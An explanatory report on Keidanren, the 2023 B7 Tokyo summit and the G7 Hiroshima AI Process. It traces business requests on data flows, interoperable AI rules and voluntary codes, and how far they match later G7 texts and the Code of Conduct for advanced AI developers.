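# Keidanren, the 2023 B7 Tokyo Summit and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

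## Keidanren, the Business 7 and the start of the Hiroshima AI Process

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, represents Japan's large companies and industry associations. In April 2023 it hosted the yearly summit of the Business 7 (B7), the main business federations of the European Union and the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). A month later the G7 leaders, joined by the EU, met in Hiroshima and started the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks between governments on generative AI, which creates text, images and other content. By the end of October the talks had produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Since February 2025 those organisations have been able to publish their answers to a common questionnaire on how they apply the code.

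Three ideas recur in the dealings between business and governments over the Process: that different national rules should work together (interoperability) so that a company need not start afresh in each country, that rules for a fast-moving technology can be voluntary, and that companies should report publicly on what they do. It is fairly easy to show that business and governments agreed on much of this, but much harder to show that business influenced governments, partly because Keidanren and the Japanese government shared a good deal of vocabulary before 2023.

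### What Keidanren is

Keidanren was founded in August 1946 to rebuild the Japanese economy after the war. In 2002 it merged with Nikkeiren, an employers' federation that had dealt with labour relations since 1948. On 1 April 2026 its members were 1,580 companies, 103 nationwide industrial associations and the regional economic organisations of all 47 prefectures. At the time of the Tokyo summit it had 1,512 member companies and 107 associations, according to Keidanren's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

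The officers listed in Keidanren's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) include the chairmen or presidents of NTT, Sony, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, as well as the heads of banks, insurers, trading houses, railways and a steelmaker. With members from so many industries, Keidanren presumably has far more AI users than AI developers, which may be why its early work on AI dealt mainly with use.

Keidanren describes its task as establishing consensus in the business community and then pressing for action. It divides the work among policy committees, and also has several boards and a meeting of the chairman and vice chairs. The organisation chart in Keidanren's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) includes committees on the digital economy, cyber security, trade and investment, and intellectual property and international standardisation. It also includes a Japanese section of Business at OECD (BIAC), the body that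 represents business at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This gives Keidanren a channel to the organisation that would later run the reporting framework for the Code. Some of Keidanren's positions start with individual members, whose requests for regulatory reform it collects every year and takes to the government. By its own count, around half of the requests in recent years have made some progress.

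Keidanren has close and regular access to ministers. Hiroshi Okuda, chairman from 2002 to 2006, sat on the government's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, and four later chairmen have served as private-sector members of major government councils, including Masakazu Tokura, who chaired Keidanren from 2021 to 2025 and during the Tokyo summit. In January 2026, Keidanren gave Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi a policy proposal and, ten days later, met her again along with other government leaders. Its committee plans for 2025 also included policy talks with leading figures in the government and ruling parties, and an evaluation of the main parties' policies.

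Lingua Sinica's *Japan Business Federation*, an outside profile, reports that observers regard Keidanren as Japan's most powerful business lobby. Keidanren writes in the 2026 report that its proposals have shaped important national policies, and points to government documents that reflect their content. But a lobby has obvious reasons to give itself credit, and later policies would also resemble its proposals if officials and executives had been thinking along the same lines all year in the same council meetings.

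### The Business 7 and Tech7

The B7 belongs to business, and governments have no seat in it. Gary Litman (2023), a senior vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes it as a private-sector analogue to the G7. He writes that the Chamber initiated it to give business a united voice, amid worries about slowing growth and fragmenting markets. Eight federations signed the 2023 recommendation:

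| Country or region | Federation |
|---|---|
| Japan | Keidanren |
| Italy | General Confederation of Italian Industry (Confindustria) |
| Canada | Canadian Chamber of Commerce |
| France | Mouvement des entreprises de France (MEDEF) |
| United States | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| United Kingdom | Confederation of British Industry (CBI) |
| Germany | Federation of German Industries (BDI) |
| European Union | BusinessEurope |

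The summit moves each year with the G7 presidency. Berlin hosted it before Tokyo, which was followed by Rome and Ottawa. The federations agree on a joint text and address it to the G7 leaders, who are free to ignore it. A B7 text is therefore better evidence of what all eight federations could accept than of what any one of them, including the host, wanted most.

Tech7 has a similar name to the B7 but a narrower membership, made up of technology industry associations from the G7 countries. It has sent recommendations to G7 leaders and ministers since 2021. In 2025 Tech7 listed nine members, none of them a B7 federation. They included JEITA for Japan, ITI for the United States, techUK for the United Kingdom, Bitkom for Germany and DIGITALEUROPE for the EU.

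The two groups also had different audiences in April 2023. The B7 wrote to the G7 leaders about the whole economy, from energy to health, while Tech7 wrote only about technology, to the digital ministers who were about to meet at Takasaki. Tech7 mentioned generative AI by name, but the B7 federations did not in their digital chapter. Tech7 has stayed involved in the Process since, and the OECD chose a Tech7 event in Paris to launch the second version of the reporting framework (OECD 2026).

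### The Tokyo summit of April 2023

Keidanren held the summit on 19 and 20 April 2023 at its headquarters in the Otemachi district of Tokyo. Tokura chaired it. According to the federation's own account, *B7東京サミット2023* (2023), he attended with Tetsuro Tomita, who chaired Keidanren's Board of Councillors, and 12 vice chairs. Another 25 people came from the other G7 countries and the EU.

The first day consisted of a reception, where Foreign Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi and the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry, Yasutoshi Nishimura, spoke. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida addressed the opening session the next morning. Discussions followed on achieving sustainable economic growth, then on strengthening solidarity among the G7, and finally on cooperation with the Global South. Shigeyuki Goto, the minister for economic and fiscal policy, gave a talk over lunch. After a joint press conference,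 Tokura and representatives of the other federations handed the recommendation to Kishida.

AI was a small part of the summit. The organisers planned three discussions that ran across five subject areas: economy and finance, trade and investment, green transformation, digital transformation, and health. Their overview of the agenda listed AI in one entry with quantum technology and metaverses, under the development and standardisation of technology. The text that came out of the meeting gave far more space to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy and food supply, and the state of the trading system than to AI.

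Kishida's priorities were similar. In his address, translated in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Opening Ceremony of the B7 Tokyo Summit 2023* (2023), he named two main concerns for Hiroshima: defending an international order based on the rule of law, and working more closely with the Global South. "Response to digitalization" came at the end of a long list of other topics, and he did not mention AI. A welcome speech is limited evidence, but nothing in it suggests that he was preparing his audience for a new AI initiative.

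Litman wrote that Prime Minister Kishida had "committed to use our input" in preparing the G7 summit. The official account, in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Handing Over of the B7 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations* (2023), is slightly more reserved. According to that record, Kishida thanked the federations and said he would like to make use of their work. Neither account ties his response to any particular request, including on AI.

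### Keidanren's starting point on AI

Keidanren, as host, influenced the wording of the recommendation. In it, the federations of the B7 (2023) called "Society 5.0 for SDGs" the key to their aims, and the phrase comes from Keidanren's own programme. In Keidanren's *Society 5.0*, human history has passed through four kinds of society, based on hunting, farming, industry and information, and digital technology is now bringing about a fifth. The SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015. The slogan means using digital technology and the imagination of many different people to solve social problems such as environmental damage and inequality.

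Society 5.0 was also a government term. Keidanren wrote in 2019 that Japan had "unveiled" the vision, and the G7 digital ministers' *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) from Takasaki attributed it to the Japanese presidency. Its appearance in both a business text and a ministerial one is therefore poor evidence that the first shaped the second.

Keidanren had applied the idea to AI four years before the summit. According to slides on the Cabinet Office's website, the Keidanren task force on AI principles wanted to promote Japanese values abroad, at a time when large American companies were setting out their own principles, and to make clear where Japanese industry stood at home. Its members also worried about competitiveness, because they thought Japan was far behind.

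The result was Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), which appeared on 19 February 2019 with five principles:

1. Use AI to bring about Society 5.0 for SDGs.
2. Use AI for diversity and inclusion.
3. Build social systems, industries and companies that are "AI-ready".
4. Develop AI of trusted quality.
5. Promote an appropriate understanding of AI.

The strategy's central term is "AI-ready", which describes a company, person or institution able to use AI effectively. Keidanren set out five levels through which a company could become AI-ready, covering its managers, specialists, other employees, and systems and data. Much of the strategy is a plan for training people and sharing data.

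The fourth principle is closest to what people now call AI governance. In it, Keidanren asked companies to make AI fair, accountable and transparent, to support research into AI whose results people can explain, and to consider privacy, security and human rights from the design stage. It preferred to settle liability when something goes wrong mainly through agreements between the parties, supported by better insurance. It also wanted companies to explore legal frameworks with government and users, but it relied mostly on companies' own rules and urged them to see this social framework as "a competitive strength, not a cost". The government had a copy of the strategy, since the Japanese version, Keidanren's *AI活用戦略* (2019), is among the meeting papers on the Cabinet Secretariat's website.

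The 2019 principles concern the use of AI in general. Keidanren wrote them before generative AI became a mass product, and they contain little about the particular dangers of very capable general-purpose models. Keidanren still described them in 2023 as "still universally applicable" in the age of generative AI and built its new proposals on them. Its successor strategy, the *AI Utilization Strategy*, changed the goal from an "AI-ready" to an "AI-powered" Japan and has separate chapters on risks and on Japan's own ability to develop AI. It came out on 17 October 2023, less than two weeks before the G7 issued its Code.

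### From the B7 summit to the reporting framework

The federations finished their recommendation before the Hiroshima AI Process existed, so they could neither endorse it nor ask for changes to it. The main dates run as follows:

- 19–20 April 2023: the B7 federations meet in Tokyo and hand Kishida their recommendation.
- 29–30 April 2023: the G7's digital ministers meet at Takasaki. They agree on an action plan for interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI, and plan to hold G7 discussions on generative AI as soon as possible.
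- 19–21 May 2023: the G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima and order the creation of the Process.
- 30 October 2023: the leaders welcome 11 Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct.
- 1 December 2023: the digital ministers endorse the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which joins the principles and the Code to an OECD report on generative AI and a set of cooperative projects.
- 7 February 2025: the OECD launches the reporting framework.

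In one sentence of the very long *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), the G7 leaders told ministers to "establish the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group". The ministers were to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that runs practical projects, and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance and intellectual property among the possible topics, but did not ask for a code of conduct. In the same paragraph, they called for interoperability between AI governance frameworks, while accepting that each member might choose its own policy instruments.

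The mandate gave business no formal seat. The leaders asked for an "inclusive" process and promised in the same paragraph to work with technology companies and other interested groups, but the working group was intergovernmental. The process also seems to have come most immediately from the ministers. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the plan for G7 talks on generative AI among the meeting's outcomes, three weeks before the leaders turned it into a named process. The federations may have helped advance the idea in the ten days between the end of the B7 summit and the leaders' decision, but the G7's governments had probably done most of the drafting by then.

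In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) of 30 October, the G7 leaders called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the Code, and asked ministers to complete the wider framework by the end of the year. The ministers did so on 1 December. They also extended the Guiding Principles, where applicable, to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on trustworthy and responsible use. In their work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency, the G7 ministers (2023) committed to developing a proposal for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable for applying the Code. The reporting framework resulted from that commitment more than a year later.

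## Compatible national rules: what the B7 asked for on data and AI

The federations made their AI requests in "Digital Transformation", the fourth chapter of the Tokyo recommendation. The chapter fills about three printed pages and is mostly about data. It gives AI two short paragraphs and also covers cyber security, disinformation, 6G mobile networks and help for developing countries. The data requests matter for AI because the federations cited data agreements as an example of what AI policy should avoid.

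### What interoperability means

The federations used the word "interoperability" throughout the chapter without defining it. It is easiest to understand next to two similar ideas. Suppose a company sells software for screening job applicants in both Japan and Germany:

- **Identical rules** (harmonisation): both countries adopt the same law, so the company has one set of duties.
- **Mutual recognition**: the laws differ, but Germany accepts software that has passed Japan's checks, and Japan does the same for Germany's.
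- **Interoperability**: the laws differ and each country applies its own, but they share enough definitions, standards and test methods for the company to reuse most of its work.

Interoperability is looser than harmonisation or mutual recognition and requires governments to give up the least. The terms overlap in practice. Keidanren's *Toward the Reconstruction of the Free and Open International Economic Order* (2022) cites mutual recognition under Japan's trade agreement with the EU as experience that Japan could use to make different standards interoperable. Tech7 used all three terms in its April 2023 statement, applying harmonisation and mutual recognition to cyber security and interoperability mainly to the rules on data transfers.

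### A patchwork of data agreements

The chapter begins with Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed at Davos in 2019. The idea is that data should cross borders freely as long as privacy and security are protected. The B7 federations listed the arrangements for transfers between five economies, some in force and others still to come:

| Between | Arrangement | Position in April 2023 |
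|---|---|---|
| Japan and the EU | Adequacy decision | In force |
| Japan and the US | US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement | In force |
| Japan and Canada | CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries | In force |
| Japan and the UK | CPTPP | To apply once the UK joined |
| The EU and the US | Data Privacy Framework, replacing the Privacy Shield | Not yet final |
| The UK and the US | Data adequacy deal | Under discussion |

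These arrangements have different members and work in different ways. In an adequacy decision, the EU finds that another country protects personal data well enough to allow transfers, while in a trade agreement, governments promise each other not to block them. A Japanese company with one customer database might rely on the adequacy decision to bring records from Frankfurt to Tokyo, and on the Digital Trade Agreement to send them on to Chicago. To send them straight from Frankfurt to Chicago, it would have had to follow the talks between the EU and the United States.

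Five economies make ten pairs, and a sixth would make 15. An agreement like the CPTPP covers several pairs at once, so governments need fewer agreements than there are pairs, but each new agreement adds its own conditions. The federations complained about this complexity but did not estimate what it cost. They did not claim that data had stopped moving, and they expected transfers between the EU and the US to continue.

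### The Club and its four disciplines

The federations' answer was a "Free and Fair Trade and Investment Club", with the G7 countries and the EU at its core. Any country could join by committing to meet certain criteria within a set time. Most of these criteria concerned ordinary trade, such as tariffs, subsidies and export restrictions, but one was a commitment to DFFT. The digital chapter set out at least four disciplines that this would involve:

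1. Data can flow freely across borders.
2. Governments do not force companies to keep data inside the country (localisation).
3. Governments do not require companies to disclose source code or algorithms.
4. Governments treat foreign digital products no worse than others.

The federations also asked the G7 to get the same four disciplines into an e-commerce agreement at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

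The Club is the clearest example of Keidanren getting its own idea into the joint text. In September 2022, Keidanren had urged Japan to propose a "Free Trade and Investment Club" at the Hiroshima summit, and its suggested criteria already included the first three disciplines. The German federation evidently thought the Club important too, since it highlighted the proposal in its short summary of the B7 recommendation.

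The rule on source code could affect AI regulation most directly. Companies want it because their source code is often a trade secret, which a government might pass to a local competitor. But a regulator investigating a faulty or discriminatory system may have good reason to look at the code. The trade ministers of the G7 (2021) opposed forced access to source code as a condition of entering a market, but added that governments needed enough flexibility to pursue "legitimate regulatory goals, including health and safety". The B7's version contains no such exception. Tech7 used broader wording, opposing "any action" that requires access to source code, algorithms or cryptographic information. Neither group discussed what this would mean for inspecting AI systems. Trade negotiators would probably add exceptions, but the business texts don't indicate how wide these should be.

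Keidanren was still urging governments to form the Club in *Establishing the WTO 2.0* (2025), published two and a half years after the summit. By then a group of WTO members had settled the text of an e-commerce agreement, but without rules on free data flow or localisation. Keidanren also reported an objection to the Club based on the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle, under which a country must normally offer all members the terms it gives its best-treated partner. It replied that the Club would be equivalent to a trade agreement, which the WTO exempts from this principle. The reply seems incomplete because, as the paper's own footnote explains, the exemption is only for agreements that free "substantially all the trade" between the parties, and the Club's tariff criterion covers only industrial goods.

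### Personal data and government access

Besides the Club, the federations supported an "institutional arrangement for partnership" in which governments, companies and academics would work to make data protection rules interoperable. They also hoped that existing transfer schemes, such as the Cross Border Privacy Rules of the Asia-Pacific economies, would be compatible with each other.

The B7 federations also wanted limits on government access to data. If a company stores personal data abroad, a foreign security agency may demand it, and the company may have to break either that country's law or its promises to customers. The federations asked the G7 to work with industry to put into practice an OECD declaration of December 2022 on government access to privately held data. They said that governments should take only what is "necessary and proportionate" for national security or the public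 interest, and that people should have effective means of redress. They also asked the G7 to consider rules for when an authority demands personal data held outside its own territory.

### The AI passage

AI first appears in a 56-word paragraph that also covers quantum technology, metaverses, space, privacy enhancement and cyber security. In it, the federations asked the G7 to set up an international framework for public-private partnership that would develop both technology and "common principles" in these fields. They argued that strong industry involvement could encourage ethical and responsible development.

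Only two paragraphs, about 110 words in total, deal specifically with AI. In the first, the federations listed the benefits they expected, including help with climate change, self-driving vehicles and personalised healthcare. In the second, they asked G7 countries to ensure that their national AI policies "prioritize interoperability and international cooperation", building on existing national policies and international standards. They wrote that this would spare governments the "extensive bilateral agreements" that data sharing had required.

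The federations did not discuss generative AI or the risks of advanced models, and the closest they came to a warning was the phrase "if well harnessed". They discussed disinformation elsewhere in the chapter without connecting it to AI. They did not ask for voluntary rules or public reporting by companies. Of the three ideas that later shaped dealings between business and the Hiroshima AI Process, the B7's AI passage contains only interoperability.

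### The case for compatible AI rules

The federations gave their reasons in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument would be something like this:

1. Companies sell the same AI products in several G7 countries.
2. G7 governments will regulate those products differently, because their legal systems and priorities differ.
3. When different rules require separate tests and paperwork for the same risk, companies pay more and nobody is safer.
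4. Governments can remove much of this duplication by sharing definitions, standards and test methods, while keeping their own laws.
5. This is easier to do before the laws are in place than afterwards, through one bilateral agreement after another.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true where tests duplicate each other, but two tests that look alike may protect different legal rights. The federations offered no evidence on how much of the burden is wasteful. The fourth is plausible for technical matters, such as how to measure a system's error rate, but less so where governments disagree about what a company is allowed to do.

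The fifth premise depends on an imperfect comparison with data. Governments need data agreements because privacy laws restrict sending personal data abroad. AI rules mostly apply to what a company sells or does within a country, so there may be no cross-border transfer for two governments to approve. A better comparison is probably safety standards for ordinary products, where the usual remedy is mutual recognition.

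A more basic objection is that compatibility does not determine how strict rules should be. Two governments could use the same definitions and the same test but set different pass marks, or agree on one that is far too low. People who want tough regulation and people who want very little can both support interoperability, which may be why eight federations from economies with different approaches could sign the request. The Club's disciplines on data, by contrast, would take particular powers away from governments.

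### Tech7 and the ministers at Takasaki

Tech7 published its statement on 25 April, five days after the B7, and the G7's digital ministers adopted their declaration and AI action plan on 30 April. All three groups supported compatible AI rules, but the B7 had the least to say about how to get them:

| Subject | B7 | Tech7 | G7 ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible rules | National AI policies should prioritise interoperability | Common principles, standards and governance approaches | Interoperability between frameworks, although policy instruments may vary |
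| Technical standards | Build on international standards | Respect industry-led standards, especially those of ISO and IEC | Encourage adoption of international standards and wider participation in writing them |
| Generative AI | No mention | Research on using it to address social problems | Further G7 talks, with work by the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI |
| Risk | No discussion | Shared terms for trustworthy AI and risk management | Risk-based rules, and tools for assessing and managing risk |
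| Joint work | Public-private partnership | Cross-border trials of AI under regulators' supervision | A workshop or roundtable of experts and innovators |

The G7 ministers' action plan is only five paragraphs long, but it has more practical content than the B7's request. The ministers treated interoperability partly as a matter of tools. If two countries accept similar methods of risk assessment, auditing or certification, a company can use much the same evidence in both, even if one has a binding law and the other has guidelines. The ministers also planned to consider support for small companies that operate internationally, and to encourage developing countries to adopt the OECD's 2019 AI Principles.

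The B7 had mixed results on data. The ministers endorsed an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, using the federations' name from ten days earlier, but did not take up the Club or mention source code. The federations also wanted a ban on data localisation. In its annex on data flows, the G7 (2023) promised only progress in "understanding the economic and societal impact" of such measures, with allowance for legitimate public policy objectives.

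### Shared views or influence

The ministers were working on AI before the federations handed over their text. In early April, according to The Japan Times (2023), Digital Minister Taro Kono hoped that the G7 would "send out a unified message" on AI. On 19 April, the day before the date on the B7 recommendation, The Japan Times (2023) reported on a draft communiqué in which the ministers planned to create an action plan on AI governance and called for faster research into generative AI.

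The news reports do not show whether that draft contained the word "interoperability". Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023) reports that the ministers were aiming for "coherent governance" with shared technology and evaluation criteria, which is close in meaning. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, Nishigata, a Japanese official, describes interoperability as the focus of the G7 working group's discussions on AI but does not say when they began. The federations could also have shown officials their own drafts before 20 April, so the dates make influence less likely but do not rule it out.

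The shared wording seems to have passed mostly from governments to business. In their 2022 action plan on data, the G7 digital ministers promised to build on "commonalities, complementarities and elements of convergence" between national approaches to foster future interoperability. The B7 federations repeated the phrase in 2023, citing the ministers' 2022 declaration as their basis, and the ministers used it again at Takasaki. The name of the data partnership probably matches because the federations were supporting a plan that officials had already discussed. Business groups also borrowed from each other. The B7 and Tech7 passages on 6G are nearly identical, down to "building innovation bridges", but their passages on AI show no such match.

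Demands that originated with business are a better test of influence than those taken from earlier G7 texts. The main one, the Club, is missing from the Takasaki declaration. The B7 text also cannot explain the ministers' interest in generative AI. Asia News Network (2023) reported that talk of ChatGPT dominated their meeting.

In their declaration, the G7 (2023) ministers said they had discussed AI with a range of interested groups at a Digital Transformation Summit on 28 April, and recognised the need to consider those groups' suggestions. They mentioned neither the B7 nor Tech7.

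## Voluntary rules: the Code of Conduct and business support for it

The G7 produced voluntary AI rules about six months after the federations met in Tokyo, though the federations had not asked for them. These rules, the eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, are soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that shape conduct without legal penalties.

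### Whom the Code addresses

The Code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on). It is open to universities and public bodies as well as companies. It does not cover a business that only buys a chatbot for its staff. The G7 set no threshold for "most advanced", such as the amount of computing used in training, so borderline developers have to decide for themselves whether the Code applies.

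Organisations are supposed to follow the Code "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". A developer whose model might help someone make a weapon should therefore test it more thoroughly than one whose model poses little danger. The G7 named some systems that organisations should not develop or deploy at all, such as those that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. Unlike the EU in its AI Act, it did not sort systems into risk levels.

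The G7 called on organisations to follow the actions in the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and did not present the Code as a replacement for law. It accepted that jurisdictions might implement the actions in different ways.

### The 11 actions

Two legal scholars, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, sort the actions into three groups:

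| Group | Actions, with their numbers in the Code |
|---|---|
| Risk management and governance | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release<br>2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release<br>5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk<br>6. Invest in security<br>7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content<br>11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property |
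| Stakeholder engagement | 3. Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do<br>4. Share information and report incidents |
| Ethical and societal considerations | 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks<br>9. Develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education<br>10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards |

Action 1 is mostly about testing. Developers should use several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some testers should be independent outsiders, and tests should take place at several points, especially before release. The G7 lists risks for developers to consider, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

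Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for each significant new release. The report should cover the system's limitations, its effects on safety and society, and the results of evaluations and red-teaming, in terms clear enough for users to act on. Under action 6, developers should protect their algorithms, servers, datasets and model weights, including against leaks by their own staff. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy.

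The Guiding Principles have the same 11 headings as the Code but little of its detail. In December 2023, the ministers extended the Principles beyond developers, while the Code still covers only developers.

### How the Process reaches Japanese companies

Most Japanese companies use AI without building advanced models, so they are more likely to encounter the Process through a domestic document, the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministries first issued the guidelines in April 2024, merging three older sets, and published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines are also soft law, and Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, has not changed that.

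The ministries divide businesses into three roles: developer, provider and business user. For example, a company that trains a language model is a developer, a company that builds the model into software for handling insurance claims is a provider, and an insurer that uses the software is a business user. One company can have more than one role. The guidelines start with principles for all three roles, followed by a part for each.

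The guidelines draw on the Process mainly through the Guiding Principles, which have their own section. The ministries also took their definition of advanced AI systems from the Process. An insurer that the G7 did not address in the Code can therefore find the Process's principles in guidance that does address it. The ministries remind companies that operate abroad to obey local laws, since rules differ between countries.

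They prefer soft law, arguing that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. Keidanren had made similar arguments in 2023.

### What Keidanren asked for

Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023) came out on 9 June, less than three weeks after the Hiroshima summit. In it, a task force called for "guardrails" on generative AI but did not ask for a code of conduct. The task force urged Japan to take the initiative on international rules, both in the Hiroshima AI Process and at the OECD, but doubted that Japan could lead in making them unless it could build innovative models of its own.

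Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) followed in October and has more on governance. Keidanren accepted that uses of AI affecting human life, human rights or other fundamental matters need appropriate regulation. For other uses, it opposed excessive restrictions and favoured a mix of voluntary effort, norms, market principles and soft law. In both papers, it wanted responsibility spread across developers, service providers and users.

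The Code met some of these requests better than others:

| Keidanren's request | What the Code contains |
|---|---|
| Regulate uses that affect human life, rights or society | No binding rules, but a call not to deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights |
| Respect voluntary efforts | Voluntary actions, while governments work on more lasting rules |
| Share duties among developers, providers and users | Actions for developers only |
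| Avoid excessive demands on developers and providers | Actions in proportion to risk, many of them "as appropriate" |
| Make guidelines specific and predictable | Broad wording, with no thresholds or pass marks |
| Keep rules consistent between countries | One list for everyone, which each jurisdiction may implement differently |
| Return appropriate profits to those who own training data | Encouragement to respect copyright, but nothing on payment |
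| Stop dominant companies from abusing their position | Nothing |

Keidanren asked the Japanese government, not the G7, for specific guidelines, so the G7 did not strictly refuse the request. The request still shows that a business group can support voluntary rules and want them to be specific. A company may prefer a detailed guideline because it can then tell when it has done enough.

The agreement between Keidanren and the G7 on voluntary rules is poor evidence that Keidanren influenced the G7. By 7 September the G7's digital ministers had already announced that they were working on guiding principles and a code of conduct, and Keidanren cited their statement in its strategy. The timing is more suggestive of influence on shared duties. The ministers extended the Guiding Principles to all AI actors in December, after Keidanren had twice asked for responsibility to be spread more widely.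 But they may have done this anyway, since it was an obvious next step once the G7 had written rules for developers.

### Transparency and trade secrets

The Code's actions on openness might seem to conflict with the business campaign against forced disclosure. In April 2023, the B7 asked for a rule against governments requiring disclosure of source code or algorithms, and in October Keidanren urged Japan to resist foreign governments' calls for "data, algorithms or generated models".

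Suppose a developer releases a model that writes software. Under action 3, it would publish what the model does well, where it fails and what the red team found, such as how often the model produced working malware. It would not have to publish the weights or the training code, and action 6 is a reason to keep the weights secret. Action 4 includes sharing safety information with other developers, the public and the authorities, but the G7 adds that such reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights". The developer can do this without giving away its algorithm, so the Code as written is compatible with the business position.

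The conflict starts when a regulator wants to check the report. A regulator who doubts the malware figure could repeat the test using the same access as any customer. But the regulator would probably need to see the training data or the company's internal records to find out whether the developer really removed dangerous material from that data. The Code includes independent testing and traceable records, but it gives regulators no right of access. A government that made such access compulsory would go further than the Code and could breach the trade rule the B7 wanted, unless negotiators had written in an exception.

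Keidanren's position is also a little uneven. It wants Japan to have a say in how other countries' AI and platforms operate, including the publication of specifications, while protecting Japanese algorithms from foreign governments. These aims are consistent if specifications reveal much less than algorithms, but a foreign supplier may see little difference. Keidanren also bases its case for protecting algorithms on the OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to data, which concerns personal data and applies to algorithms only by analogy.

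### Support from business after the Code

Business groups began to support the Process by name in 2024, but few of them mentioned the Code.

Keidanren's *Joint Statement 2024 from US-Japan Digital Economy Private Working Group* (6 February 2024) gives the views of industry in both countries. It calls on the two governments to keep leading international rule-making on the basis of the Process's "achievements to date", which by then included the Code. It also favours flexible approaches that respect companies' voluntary efforts, and accepts self-regulation "where appropriate". The statement's publication by Keidanren is good evidence that Keidanren approved of it, but it lists no signatories.

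In May 2024, after their summit in Rome, the eight B7 federations, including Keidanren, issued *Leading the transitions together*. They gave AI its own chapter, which they had not done in Tokyo, and discussed its misuse by criminals, terrorists and autocratic governments. Building on the Process, they "fully" supported the G7 in establishing "human-centered principles and standards". They also backed the outcomes of the Hiroshima summit, but that summit only started the Process and did not produce the Code. The federations also wanted to prevent diverging regulations and "excessive burdens" on companies.

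The clearest support for the Code came from Tech7 (2024), to which Keidanren does not belong. In a statement of 15 October, its associations asked governments to work with industry to promote the Code and "its voluntary adoption across countries". They also wanted common definitions of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "risk thresholds", and called co-design with the technology industry the only way to achieve effective AI governance. Developers know things about their models that governments need to learn, but they also have an interest in light rules, and Tech7 did not discuss that interest.

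The B7's priorities for 2025 focused more on adoption. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025) matches the federations' requests with a G7 leaders' statement on AI, on subjects such as computing power, energy, skills and shared standards. It mentions neither the Process nor the Code. The Chamber takes the matches as a sign of the B7's influence, but some involve very general aims, such as preparing workers for AI and expanding AI education, which governments might well have chosen anyway. The Chamber's *Digital Regulatory* (2025), a summary of the B7's requests, repeats the call for interoperable AI regulation and adds that 44% of European businesses cite regulation as the main barrier to adopting AI.

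*Business at Crossroads* (2026), which the B7 federations adopted in Paris in June, calls the Hiroshima Process a "valuable foundation" for governance that works internationally and recommends that the G7 continue to support it. In an opening statement to the paper, Keidanren's president, Yoshinobu Tsutsui, mentions the "bright side and dark side" of new technologies, starting with AI, but does not mention the Process.

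| Text | Names the Process | Names the Code | Keidanren's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan statement, February 2024 | Yes | No | Published it; no signatories listed |
| B7, May 2024 | Yes | No | One of eight issuing federations |
| Tech7, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
| B7 requests of 2025, as matched by the Canadian Chamber of Commerce | No | No | Member of the B7 |
| B7, June 2026 | Yes | Not in the digital chapter | Member of the B7; president's statement |

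These texts show Keidanren supporting the Process and voluntary rules in general, but none shows it formally endorsing the Code. It may have done so elsewhere, perhaps in a speech or a paper in Japanese. The omission may not mean much, because the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the Code. Keidanren is a federation, so that commitment is up to its members.

### The case for and against voluntary rules

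The first argument for voluntary rules is speed. The G7 had a Code five months after its leaders ordered the Process. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text was not published until July 2024. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because its lawmakers had to agree on duties that authorities could enforce, while the G7 left many of the hardest questions open. The G7 can also revise the Code without the approval of seven parliaments, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

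Voluntary rules may also spread more widely. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that 49 countries and regions supported the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. They also compared the Code with the laws and guidance in place across the G7 in 2024 and found them highly compatible. The Code is therefore a plausible common reference point for governments with different systems. These findings are weaker evidence that the Code changes what developers do, because the Friends Group consists of governments and the Code's broad wording is easy to reconcile with almost any national policy.

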